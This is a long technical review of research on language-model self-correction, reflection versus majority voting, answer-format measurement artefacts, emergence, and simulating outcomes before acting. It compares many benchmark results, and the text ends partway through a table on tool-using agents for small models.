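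The prompt described the solution as "a previous attempt" and asked the model to solve the problem independently. It did not suggest that the solution was wrong or ask for criticism.

On about 60 problems from two 2026 mathematics competitions, accuracy rose from 53.8% on the first attempt to 63.6% after ten retries. The fifth attempt was already more accurate than a vote over ten independent answers, with 68.6% fewer generated tokens. Five attempts of equal length would have saved only 50%, so each retry must have used, on average, a little over half as many tokens as a fresh solution, perhaps because the model could reuse steps it had worked out earlier.

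With roughly equal compute, reflection scored 2.1 points higher than voting, little more than one problem out of 60. Voting evidently achieved most of the same improvement. Wu and colleagues give no margin of error for the comparison, so the saving in tokens is more impressive than the lead in accuracy.

They also tried telling the model to check and correct its previous solution, which raised accuracy to only 60.4%. That is 6.6 points above the first attempt, whereas Self-Refine gave Mirzaei's models no improvement over a single chain of thought. But it would be about a point below voting if the retries used about as much compute as they did with the neutral prompt. Showing the model a solution to a different problem lowered accuracy to 50.6%, so the gain did not come simply from adding text to the prompt.

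With the neutral prompt, each retry corrected 3.8% of wrong answers and made 2.0% of right ones wrong. Both rates are low, but the formula for repeated revision gives an accuracy limit of about 65%, well above the model's starting accuracy, so many small improvements could add up.

Across five competitions, ten retries improved on the first answer by an average of 4.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.6 for the 4B model and 6.2 for the 8B model, though the 1.7B model's score fell by about a point in one competition. The researchers compared retrying with voting at equal cost only for the 4B model, so these figures don't show which works better for a 1.7B model.

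### Why the results differ

Unequal compute explains much of the conflict with *Refining Over Resampling*, and a different version of the model may explain more. But unequal compute can't explain the result for Qwen3-4B, where reflection beat voting while using fewer tokens.

Task difficulty could matter because voting fails when the most common answer is wrong, however many samples it draws. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the task was to find the expected length of the end piece of a stick after five random cuts. Of 11 independent answers, three gave the same wrong value and two gave the right one, so the vote failed. The retrying model changed its approach and reached the right answer on its eleventh attempt. The most common answer is probably wrong more often on hard competition problems.

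But difficulty alone is a poor explanation. In Bilal and colleagues' experiments, revision lost to voting on AIME 2025, which is also a hard competition. Mirzaei found that with the 1.5B model, Self-Refine trailed voting on easy, medium and hard MATH-500 problems, although those groups were small.

Accuracy clearly depends on the method used. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg et al., 2026) compared several methods on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Even with the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, self-refinement scored below a single chain of thought. With the same model, voting reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and *mixture-of-agents* 71.4% at comparable estimated running times. In mixture-of-agents, several calls write answers, and later calls read all of them and write new ones.

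Each of these scores has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the lead over voting is uncertain. Still, the two methods that did best gave the model several attempts to compare, while self-refinement gave it one draft and its own criticism. A model may find it easier to notice that two solutions disagree than to find a fault in one. Retrying with the last solution in view could work in a similar way, because the model can compare its new solution with the previous one. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

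Reasoning training is the other plausible cause. Qwen3-4B reasoned at length before every retry. Mirzaei and Wunderlich and colleagues used models without this training, and Bilal and colleagues turned the reasoning modes off. Long reasoning could let a small model test its previous solution before deciding whether to keep it. The gain of 6.6 points from a plain request to check and correct supports this explanation, because the same kind of request did little for the models without reasoning training.

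These experiments don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the method, because Wu and colleagues tested both prompts only with reasoning on. Running Qwen3-4B with reasoning on and off, using the same problems and the same number of tokens as a vote, would show how much of its advantage depends on reasoning and how much on the neutral prompt.

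## Checks on how the gains are measured

In Mirzaei's experiment, some of Self-Refine's deficit came from a token limit that cut off long solutions. Measurement problems like this can change a model's score even when its reasoning hasn't changed. A program usually marks these benchmarks by searching each reply for a final answer, and it counts the reply as wrong if it finds none. A second attempt can therefore raise accuracy just by putting the answer where the program can find it, or lower accuracy by running out of tokens before it gives an answer.

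Chen and colleagues measured how much of the apparent effect of self-correction arises this way. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and Gemma 4 12B on arithmetic, multiple-choice, trivia and programming questions. Each model answered and then reviewed its answer up to twice, with no outside feedback. The main results cover 29 combinations of model, task and prompt wording, each with 164 to 400 questions.

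### Content and format

Since an unreadable answer counts as wrong, the change in accuracy splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{gain} = \underbrace{\text{repaired} - \text{damaged}}_{\text{content}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{recovered}}_{\text{format}} \;-\; \underbrace{\text{lost}}_{\text{format}}.$$

Each term is a share of all questions, but "repaired" and "damaged" count only those where the program could read both answers. "Recovered" means the first answer was unreadable and the second was right, and "lost" means the first was right and the second was unreadable.

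Here is a made-up example with 100 questions, in which the model never changes an answer that the program could read.

| First answer | Second answer | Questions | Right at first | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Unreadable | Readable | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| Readable | Unreadable | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Unreadable | Unreadable | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy rises from 62% to 72%, but the content part of this gain is zero. The 10 points come from 12 recovered answers minus 2 lost ones. Applying the net-gain formula to the raw scores would credit the model with repairing 12 of its 38 errors. The extra points help anyone who needs readable answers, but a higher token limit might have supplied them without any review.

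In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the format effect exceeded the content effect by a median of 5.5 points. The largest apparent gain was 14.5 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Of those points, 13.8 came from recovered answers.

Unreadable answers can also distort comparisons between large and small models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a marking program failed to find an answer in models' responses to MMLU-Pro. For Llama 3 models, the failure rate was 26% at 1 billion parameters, 47% at 3 billion, 16% at 8 billion and 6% at 70 billion. Smaller models usually had higher failure rates, though in the Apertus family the rate was higher for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the 8-billion one.

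Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, found that 49 of 450 replies from Qwen models to competition maths problems hit a limit of 2,048 tokens without giving a final answer, compared with 5 of 300 from DeepSeek models. A method that lets the model continue would therefore have more unfinished replies to recover with Qwen, whether or not it improved reasoning. The comparison also depended on marking. DeepSeek trailed Qwen by 7.9 points at first, but led by 6.9 after three language models rechecked some of the answers marked wrong. This reversal is partly due to uneven rechecking, which covered nearly all of DeepSeek's failures but fewer than a third of Qwen's.

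Yan and colleagues' Self-Refine scores on GPQA and Bilal and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-2B both need checking for unreadable answers.

### The same questions with different prompts

Chen and colleagues found the problem in their own first results. Their prompts showed the answer format with a placeholder, and models sometimes copied the placeholder instead of filling it in. The review prompt also encouraged models to redo the whole solution, which often used up the token limit. The researchers rewrote the prompts, raised the limits and reran eight combinations. The table gives the change in accuracy after review, in points, with the content part in brackets.

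| Model and test | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, ARC | +0.7 (+4.4) | −4.0 (−4.7) |
| 0.8B, GSM8K | −9.0 (+1.3) | +1.0 (+1.0) |
| 0.8B, MMLU | 0.0 (+0.7) | +2.0 (−2.3) |
| 2B, ARC | −13.7 (−0.4) | −2.3 (−5.3) |
| 2B, GSM8K | −21.3 (−9.0) | −1.7 (−2.3) |
| 2B, MMLU | −5.3 (+0.4) | +8.0 (−2.3) |
| 4B, ARC | +8.0 (+2.2) | +3.0 (+0.3) |
| 4B, GSM8K | −6.8 (−0.3) | +1.0 (−0.3) |

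(ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions.) The overall effect changed sign in four of the eight rows. Reviewing its arithmetic seemed to harm Qwen3.5-4B with the original prompts and help it slightly with the new ones, but the content part of the effect stayed at −0.3. Kim found a much larger loss for the same model on the same benchmark, so it would help to know how many of the revised answers in that study were readable.

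Chen and colleagues describe the content part as small and stable across the two sets of prompts. That is true of most rows, but it moved by 9 points for the 0.8B model on ARC and by almost 7 for the 2B model on GSM8K. The ARC figure may be due to misread answers, because the original program sometimes took a stray letter from unfinished reasoning as the answer.

A further test changed only the wording of the review prompt. Qwen3.5-4B gained 10.5 points on MMLU with a prompt for a brief check, but lost 1 point with a prompt to work through the problem again. The content part of the score change was zero both times.

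They also tried a published prompt by Li and colleagues, which tells a model to keep its answer if it is confident and update it otherwise. The prompt had raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 74.9% to 77.1%, but it left Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 89.5% to 85.5%. It asks for the answer between pairs of hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings, so the program sometimes misread the reply.

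### Forcing a readable answer

When the first answer is unreadable and the second is right, the split does not distinguish between a model that had the right answer all along and one that worked it out during the review. To separate these cases, Chen and colleagues kept the text of both attempts, added a short phrase asking for the final answer, and used *constrained decoding*, which allows the model to produce only a valid option letter or a number. This makes every answer readable. If format explained all the cases where a right answer followed an unreadable one, the gain would shrink to the content part.

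Constrained decoding closed a median 71% of the gap between the total effect and the content part in the six combinations where at least 8% of first answers were unreadable, the researchers' cut-off for this comparison. (The paper puts the number of combinations at eight in one place and 14 in another, but only six in its results meet the cut-off.) For the 0.8B model on MMLU, an apparent gain of 2.0 points became a loss of 1.7.

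On MMLU, however, gains of 4.8 points for the 4B model and 5.3 points for the 9B model remained, although their content parts were only 0 and 0.7. Chen and colleagues suggest that the content part may miss real changes among the unreadable answers, or that asking for a final answer may itself prompt some new thinking. Some first attempts may also have stopped partway through the working. The model would then have had to guess when forced to answer, whereas the review let it finish. That would be a real benefit of extra computation, but not evidence that the model had found a mistake.

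Another test supports the format explanation for arithmetic. When Qwen3.5-4B gave unreadable GSM8K answers under the original prompts, adding "Therefore, my final answer is" produced the right answer 63.5% of the time, compared with 19% for two full rounds of review.

### Which models change their answers

Model size still mattered after the format effects were removed. The table averages the results on ARC, GSM8K and MMLU, using the rewritten prompts and only the questions where both answers were readable.

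| Qwen3.5 model | Answers changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 13.9% | −2.0 points |
| 2B | 10.1% | −3.3 points |
| 4B | 0.2% | 0.0 points |
| 9B | 1.6% | +0.1 points |

The two smallest models often changed their answers, and the changes lowered accuracy in five of the six combinations of model and test. The larger models almost always repeated their original answers, and Gemma 4 12B changed none of its readable answers on its three tests. The exception was trivia, where the 4B and 9B models changed 11% and 19% of their answers and gained 3.0 and 0.7 points.

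The odds of a harmful change were 21 times as high for the two small models as for the 4B and 9B models, but this comparison includes only four models, one of each size. When Chen and colleagues treated each model as a single observation, the p-value was one in three, the lowest possible with so few models. Something about these models other than their size could explain the difference.

The researchers also ran all the Qwen models with thinking mode off, so the results don't carry over to Wu and colleagues' Qwen3-4B, which reasoned at length before each retry. They decided to exclude combinations with 25% or more unreadable answers only after seeing their first results. The rule is sensible, but adding it at that point makes the study a less independent test.

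With the same procedure, accuracy rose by 8 to 27.5 points on two far larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the content part of the gain was zero every time. But between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, so this mainly shows that long-winded models can run out of tokens at any size.

### The squeeze between signal and headroom

If reviewing every answer lowers accuracy, a system could accept revisions only when the model was unsure of its first answer. This requires *headroom*, the accuracy that perfect selection would add over accepting every revision or accepting none, whichever is more accurate. It also requires a signal, such as the model's stated confidence, that identifies which answers are worth revising.

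Chen and colleagues report that the smallest models have room to improve by choosing which revisions to accept, but their confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Larger models' confidence is more useful, but they have little room to improve this way. For example, perfect selection would have added 5.5 points to the 0.8B model's score on MMLU, while accepting every readable revision lowered it by 2.3. But the model was less confident in a wrong answer than in a right one only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers estimate that this figure would have to be about 78% for the model to gain even one point.

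Their description fits only some of the small-model results. In three of the six combinations, the researchers found that no signal, however good, would reach the one-point target, so too little headroom was the problem there too. The 2B model came close on GSM8K, with 74% against a required 76%. All six combinations failed a stricter test that made no assumption about the shape of the confidence data, but that test used fewer than 150 questions per combination and could easily have missed a gain of a point or two.

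The evidence is clearer that the larger models had little room to improve through selection. Even at the top of the margin of error, perfect selection between the first and revised answers would have added at most 3.6 points in any combination, largely because the two answers were nearly always the same. A better confidence measure would therefore do little for these models without a review procedure that produces different answers.

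Only Qwen3.5-9B on trivia questions had both enough room to improve and a good enough signal. The model gained half a point when the researchers applied a confidence measure chosen in advance to held-out questions.

### When the correct answer leaks into the loop

If revision stops as soon as an oracle marks an answer correct, the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one, so even a model that can't judge its own work can appear good at self-correction.

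Huang and colleagues tested self-correction in GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the correct answer was used to decide when the model should stop revising. When the model relied on its own judgement, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round and was 41.8% after two. Each question has five options, so two different random guesses among the remaining four would fix half of the errors and raise accuracy to 87.9%. Guessing could therefore account for nearly all of the gain.

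A weak model has more errors to fix, so the leak can favour it most. This is a reason for caution about Shinn and colleagues' Wikipedia test, in which text-davinci-003 gained more from Reflexion than GPT-4 did. The result shows that the weaker model could use feedback on whether it had been right, but not that it could have judged this for itself. (Feedback from a program's tests is different if the tests will also be available in actual use.)

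Similarly, the feedback stage can give the model instructions that the first prompt didn't make clear. One of Madaan and colleagues' tasks was to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but only the feedback stage clearly asked for all of them. When Huang and colleagues put this requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

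### A step or a slope

Scoring can also create a sharp threshold. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities for which performance stays near chance up to some critical scale and is far better beyond it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of score creates many of these jumps. For example, as a model's chance of getting each step of a four-step problem right goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, an all-or-nothing score rises sharply, but the expected number of wrong steps falls steadily from 2 to 1.2 to 0.4.

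Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, and the jump in scores between smaller and larger models became a gradual improvement. When they tested on more questions, the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the sums at all, scored above chance. They did not rule out real jumps, and later researchers have found some.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. On MMLU and GSM8K, the models stayed near chance until their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell to about 2.2. The threshold on MMLU remained when the researchers scored the probability of the right option instead of counting right answers, but performance climbed gradually once loss fell below it. Models of different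 sizes performed alike at the same loss, so the threshold depended on pretraining loss rather than model size.

More abrupt changes appear within single training runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied models with 14 to 410 million parameters on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply. The timing varied with the random starting point, and larger models usually got there sooner. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) likewise found that the scores of models differing only in their random starting point fell into two clusters, even when the score was continuous. The choice of score therefore explains some apparent thresholds but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on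 models' internal workings, takes the same view.

None of these experiments measured self-correction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, reasonably suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds when the metric, prompt and subset of questions change. The minimums proposed for self-refinement have done badly by this standard. Whether Song and colleagues' smallest models gained anything depended on how those models expressed their verdicts, and Tang and colleagues' threshold looked different when engineers rated the documents.

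The closest result to a sudden change with model size is the drop in changed answers from 10.1% with Qwen3.5-2B to 0.2% with the 4B model. On those tests, reviewing its work didn't hurt the 4B model as it had the 2B model, but it didn't help either. With one model at each size, we can't tell whether a 3B model would fall halfway between the two.

The evidence favours a gradual rise in gains over a sudden jump, though the experiments are too coarse to rule out a jump for some particular skill. Even if a model learns each skill suddenly, it learns different skills at different times, so a benchmark that averages over hundreds of questions would still tend to show a gradual rise.

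## Simulating outcomes before acting

Simulation is meant to help a model catch mistakes while it can still choose a different action, whereas in self-refinement the model looks for them after it has written its answer. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen robot that slices raw chicken on a board and then chops salad vegetables on the same board. Both actions succeed and no error appears, but the salad is contaminated and the robot cannot undo that later.

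A robot that simulated first would go through four steps before touching the vegetables:

1. Propose some actions, such as using the board as it is or washing it first.
2. Predict what each action would cause. The unwashed board would pass bacteria to the vegetables.
3. Score the predicted results.
4. Choose the action with the best score.

If $\hat{s}(a)$ is the predicted result of action $a$ and $v$ is the scoring function, the model selects $\arg\max_a v(\hat{s}(a))$. To look further ahead, it predicts the result of a second action from the predicted state, then a third, and scores the final state. The predictor is called a *world model* and can be the same language model, a different one or a program.

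The model has to predict results, judge them, correctly decide when a simulation is worth running, and use what it finds. It also has to propose at least one good action, since simulation only helps it choose among the actions it has proposed.

### How prediction errors compound

Errors compound over predicted steps just as they do over the steps of a maths problem. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability $p$, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. Over ten steps, that is 35% with 90% accuracy per step and 90% with 99% accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy per step still predicts two steps correctly 81% of the time, and an agent that then acts and sees the real result can start its next simulation from a correct state.

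*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction and planning in a text-only grid world of rooms, doors and coloured objects. In one task, models received a list of actions and had to give the agent's final position and direction. In another, they had to write a list of actions that would take the agent to an object. The planning horizon in the last column is the solution length at which a model succeeds half the time.

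| Model | Predicts 4–6 actions | Predicts 26 or more | Plans up to 10 actions | Plans 21–30 actions | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 88% | 60% | about 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 77% | 100% | 48% | about 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 74% | 98% | 45% | about 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 47% | 61% | 8% | about 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 18% | 39% | 0% | under 7 |
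| Llama 4 Scout | 88% | 5% | 17% | 0% | under 7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93% | 14% | 12% | 0% | under 7 |

The simple formula fits Llama 4 Scout fairly well at moderate lengths. With 96% accuracy per action, it gives about 71%, 59% and 43% for typical sequences of 7–10, 11–15 and 16–25 actions. The model scored 69%, 65% and 40%.

Planning was much harder than predicting. Qwen2.5-72B could usually work out where five actions would lead, but it rarely found a working plan of ten actions or fewer. This comparison is rough because the two tasks used different levels. The Claude models' written working suggests one reason for the gap. They tried an L-shaped route, shifted it if something was in the way, and accepted the first route that looked clear. Some levels have no clear route of this kind, so a model that proposes only such routes will fail them even if it predicts outcomes accurately.

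With three attempts instead of one, Kimi's chance of producing at least one valid plan rose from 75% to 95%, while Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 5% to 9%. Simulating three plans and choosing a valid one could therefore raise Kimi's success rate by up to 20 percentage points but Qwen's by at most 4, even if Qwen judged the plans perfectly. Malek and colleagues did not test this selection step.

An earlier paper, *When Is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) by Ziru Chen and colleagues, studied the judging step in tree search, the approach behind Tree of Thoughts. Tree search clearly beat ranking complete answers only when the judge was right at least 90% of the time, and the language models tested as judges fell short of that. The result sets a minimum for judging accuracy, though the exact figure may not hold for other tasks or current models.

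### Agents with a perfect simulator

If the simulator is always right, any failure must come from another step. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that can read images. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, navigating rooms, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The simulator was a copy of the real environment, and agents could choose to try an action there first.

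| Model | Tasks in which it simulated | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

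Six models did worse with the simulator. The two GPT-5 models did slightly better, though the differences could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 did improve from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake task. When every model had to simulate before acting, average success was lower on all four tasks than with no simulator.

Qian and colleagues report that larger models were more reluctant to simulate. That holds within each GPT generation and between the two larger Qwen models, but the 7B Qwen model was both the weakest and the most reluctant. It is also the only small model in the experiment, and it used the simulator so rarely that its unchanged score is hardly evidence about whether simulation could help it. (The paper's headline figure of under 1% usage comes from a separate set of questions about images, for which a video generator made the predictions.)

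According to GPT-4o's classification of the failures, agents often went in circles or kept replanning after a simulation, which suggests they had trouble using the results. But in the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, each simulation also uses one of the agent's limited steps. Some agents may have failed because they had fewer real moves left, which would be a fault of the set-up rather than the model.

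### Simulating each step of a written plan

Lu and colleagues had more success when they had models simulate actions while writing the plan. Six models wrote action sequences for 100 cooking tasks. Before each action, the model had to predict how it would change the kitchen, check for hazards and revise the action if necessary. A program then ran the finished plan and counted failures, without giving the model any feedback. The researchers also tried one round of Self-Refine, in which the model reviewed its whole plan against a checklist.

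| Model | Failures per plan | With Self-Refine | With simulation | Plans with no failures, before and after simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.86 | 1.62 | 0.81 | 13% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 0.84 | 11% → 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.47 | 3.01 | 1.45 | 17% → 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.54 | 7.10 | 2.89 | 1% → 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.53 | 6.76 | 5.30 | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 6.15 | 5.72 | 5.44 | 1% → 1% |

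Simulation reduced failures for every model, but by only 19% for Llama and 12% for Qwen. Almost every plan from those two models still had a failure, so the improvement would be of little use in a kitchen.

Lu and colleagues suggest that Self-Refine failed with the weaker models because they lacked the reasoning capacity to criticise their own plans. They did not test this explanation, and it fits Gemini badly, since Gemini had the fewest failures at first and Self-Refine added more. Poor first plans did not rule out a large gain from simulation, which removed 56% of DeepSeek's failures even though it started with as many as Llama. DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger, at 685 billion parameters, so these results fit a benefit that grows with size. But the three open models come from different companies, so comparing them can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

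A further test prompted GPT-5.4 for prediction and judgement separately. Prompting the model only to track the state of the kitchen cut the failures that block an action, such as picking up an egg with full hands, from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but hidden failures such as contamination stayed at about 1.1. Prompting it only to check for safety halved the hidden failures and barely changed the others. GPT-5.4 could evidently track the state of the kitchen without detecting that the result was dangerous.

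### Simulations that lack information

A model may also predict badly because it doesn't know how a particular program or website works. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B and two Claude Sonnet models on tasks in web browsers and desktop software. The models picked the true next screen from two options 77% to 86% of the time (guessing would give 50%). When they wrote a whole procedure, only 50% to 65% of their plans matched the software's tutorials. This rose to 85% to 95% when the models could read retrieved tutorials. However, the plans were graded against tutorials, so retrieval may have supplied much of the answer, and there were only 40 tasks.

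Success on complete tasks is better evidence. Across the three models and two benchmarks, simulation without tutorials raised success by 1 to 3 points over acting directly. R-WoM, which simulates with tutorials in view, raised it by 4 to 11 points. Giving a model the tutorials without simulation changed success by between −0.7 and +4.5 points, so the combination worked better than either part alone. (The tasks in this comparison were ones for which tutorials existed.)

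The benefit also depended on how many steps ahead the models simulated. Without tutorials, success levelled off and then fell when simulations went beyond two steps, but with tutorials it kept rising up to three. One would expect this if prediction errors compound and tutorials reduce the error at each step.

In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) had models simulate whole attempts at a task, choose the most promising one and then run it for real. In the basic version, the model predicted each result from a description in its prompt. In their own version, it could first look up information in the real system, such as a customer's record, but could not change anything. They also tested a version of Qwen that its developers had trained to predict results. The table gives average success rates across eight sets of customer-service,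 app and office tasks, first for one simulated attempt and then for the best of 16.

| Model | Predicts from the prompt | Trained to predict | Can look things up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11% → 21% | 31% → 49% | 45% → 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% → 20% | – | 52% → 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16% → 27% | – | 48% → 74% |

When predicting from the prompt, GPT-5.4 did about as badly as the Qwen model, which has 35 billion parameters and uses only 3 billion of them for each token. Neither model could work out by reasoning what was in a customer record it hadn't seen. Once Qwen could look things up, it did three times as well as GPT-5.4 without that access. Extra attempts also helped more when the simulations were accurate. Going from one attempt to 16 added 10 points for Qwen when it predicted from the prompt and about 17 with either improvement.

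### Predicting what a program will print

Programs are a good test of simulation because a computer can check each prediction exactly. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) had models write a program for a competition problem, predict what it would print on the example tests, and then submit or fix it, all without running the code.

They first tried this with two existing 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-32B and Meta's Code World Model (CWM), and both got worse. On DMC, one of the two problem sets, Qwen fell from 44.7% to 34.1% and CWM from 49.0% to 44.2%. On the other, LCB-IO, they fell by 20.1 and 7.4 points respectively. The chance of solving a problem at least once in ten tries hardly changed, so the loop made single attempts less reliable, but the models could still find solutions. The researchers saw that the models predicted outputs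 poorly and ignored the feedback.

CWM correctly predicted the output of its own DMC programs only 57.7% of the time. If it were equally accurate on correct and incorrect programs, and its errors were independent, a correct program would appear to pass all three tests 19% of the time. Most working programs would then appear to fail, and the loop could lead the model to change them.

Maimon and colleagues then trained the base version of CWM to predict outputs as well as solve problems. CWM's prediction accuracy rose to 80.2%, and the same kind of loop now raised accuracy on DMC from 57.8% for the first program to 63.2% for the final one. The model repaired about 25% of its wrong programs and damaged about 9% of its right ones.

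The benefit over ordinary training was smaller. A version of CWM trained only to solve problems scored 60.8% without any loop, so learning to simulate added 2.4 points on DMC and 1.3 on LCB-IO. The loop also used extra computation, averaging 3.3 rounds of writing or fixing. Choosing the best of ten separate programs by their predicted outputs worked better than repeatedly fixing one, just as repeated sampling outperformed self-refinement in Mirzaei's experiments.

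Small models could also learn to predict program outputs. On a test with short Python functions, adding explanations of how programs run to the training data raised accuracy from 37.5% to 68.0% for a 3B Qwen model and from 48.5% to 75.5% for a 7B one. After further training on both prediction and problem-solving, the 7B model correctly predicted the outputs of its own DMC programs 68.4% of the time. This was better than the original CWM did with its own programs, though the 7B model's programs may have been easier to follow. Using its predictions to choose among its programs also improved the 7B model's results, but they fell further short of those from running the tests than CWM's did.

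### Learning when to simulate

*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to decide at each turn whether to simulate. The version based on Qwen3-8B scored 56.2% on a mix of maths, science, data and web tasks. The same base model, trained by trial and error without this structure, scored 47.6% and used more tokens.

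Much of that gap probably arose because only the first model had also learned from worked examples produced with OpenAI's o4-mini. When both kinds of training used examples based on o4-mini, the structured kind was ahead by only 1.2 to 3.5 points. In a 30B version, removing the predicted states from the training examples lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.2%, a difference small enough to be chance, while removing the ordinary free-form reasoning lowered it to 46.8%. A small model can evidently learn to plan selectively, but simulation itself seems to contribute only modestly.

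### A small simulator for a larger planner

To reduce computing costs, a small model could make the predictions while a larger model plans. *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) tested this on 24 tasks that required tools from several online services. It compared three simulators, the smallest of which was Arctic-AWM-4B, in two planning systems. One system simulated a single sequence of tool calls, and the other searched through many. The scores below are a language model's ratings out of 100.

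| Planner | No simulation | 4B simulator | Larger simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, single sequence | 36.1 | 36.4 | 37.5 and 42.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, search | 36.1 | 30.1 | 44.8 and 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single sequence | 56.6 | 49.3 | 52.1 and 50.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, search | 56.6 | 36.0 | 38.7 and 38.1 |

The 4B simulator came last in every row. With gpt-oss-120b and search, it also used about six times as many tokens as acting directly.

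When Claude was the planner, it performed worse with every simulator, including Claude itself, than with none. The comparison put simulation at a disadvantage, because the agent without a simulator saw the real result of each tool call and could adapt, while the agents with simulators could not revise their plans when a call failed. A fairer test would let the agent simulate and then adjust to the real results.

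The 4B model's scores are weak evidence for two further reasons. The model came from a project that built artificial environments for training agents, so it may have been trained to use tools rather than to predict their replies. The paper's token totals also imply that several of the single-sequence results cover only 8 to 11 tasks, so the simulators may not all have been tested on the same tasks.

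### Whether failures at 32 billion parameters rule out a size threshold

The losses of Qwen3-32B and CWM do not rule out a minimum parameter count, since the minimum could be higher than 32 billion. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did worse even with a perfect simulator, so the minimum would have to be above 72 billion.

The better argument against a size threshold is that training changed the result while the number of parameters stayed the same. Simulating its programs lowered CWM's accuracy before the extra training and raised it afterwards. Li and colleagues' Qwen model went from 21% to 49% with training and to 61% with access to the missing information. We can't predict from parameter count whether simulation will help such a model.

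A minimum level of skill is still plausible. For CWM on competition problems, the loop may start to help when output prediction accuracy is somewhere between 58% and 80%. That range is uncertain because the training also taught CWM to respond to test results, and a model that doesn't use its predictions gains nothing from making better ones.

It is still unclear whether an off-the-shelf 4B or 8B model would gain from looking one or two steps ahead with good information about its surroundings. In these experiments, the 7B vision model hardly ever simulated outcomes, the 4B model only made predictions for larger planners, and the other small models had special training.

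## Trials of whole agent systems on small and large models

An agent with real tools can run a command and read the output instead of predicting it. It works inside a *scaffold*, the code and prompts that organise a model's calls, tools and memory and sometimes divide the work between several copies of the model. Trials of complete scaffolds test agents much as people use them. But each scaffold changes many things at once, and the trials have produced conflicting results about whether weak, middling or strong models gain the most.

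### What the environment supplies

A tool can supply missing facts, and it can also expose errors the model would have missed. A compiler, for example, rejects code with a missing bracket however confident the model is. Compilers very rarely reject valid code, so the ratio $T/F$ in the gain formula is very large for such errors.

A small model can still fail by calling the tool in the wrong format, misunderstanding the reply or acting on it badly.

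### Tools for small models

*Rethinking Scale* (Wang, 2026) tested 27 open models, nearly all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on 20 sets of financial tasks such as question answering, summarising and predicting bankruptcy. Each model first answered directly, then worked as a single agent with a calculator, Wikipedia search and web search. In the third set-up, a supervisor passed each task to one of three specialist agents.

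| Set-up | Quality relative to direct answers | Runs with a valid response | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 99.7% | 2,356 |
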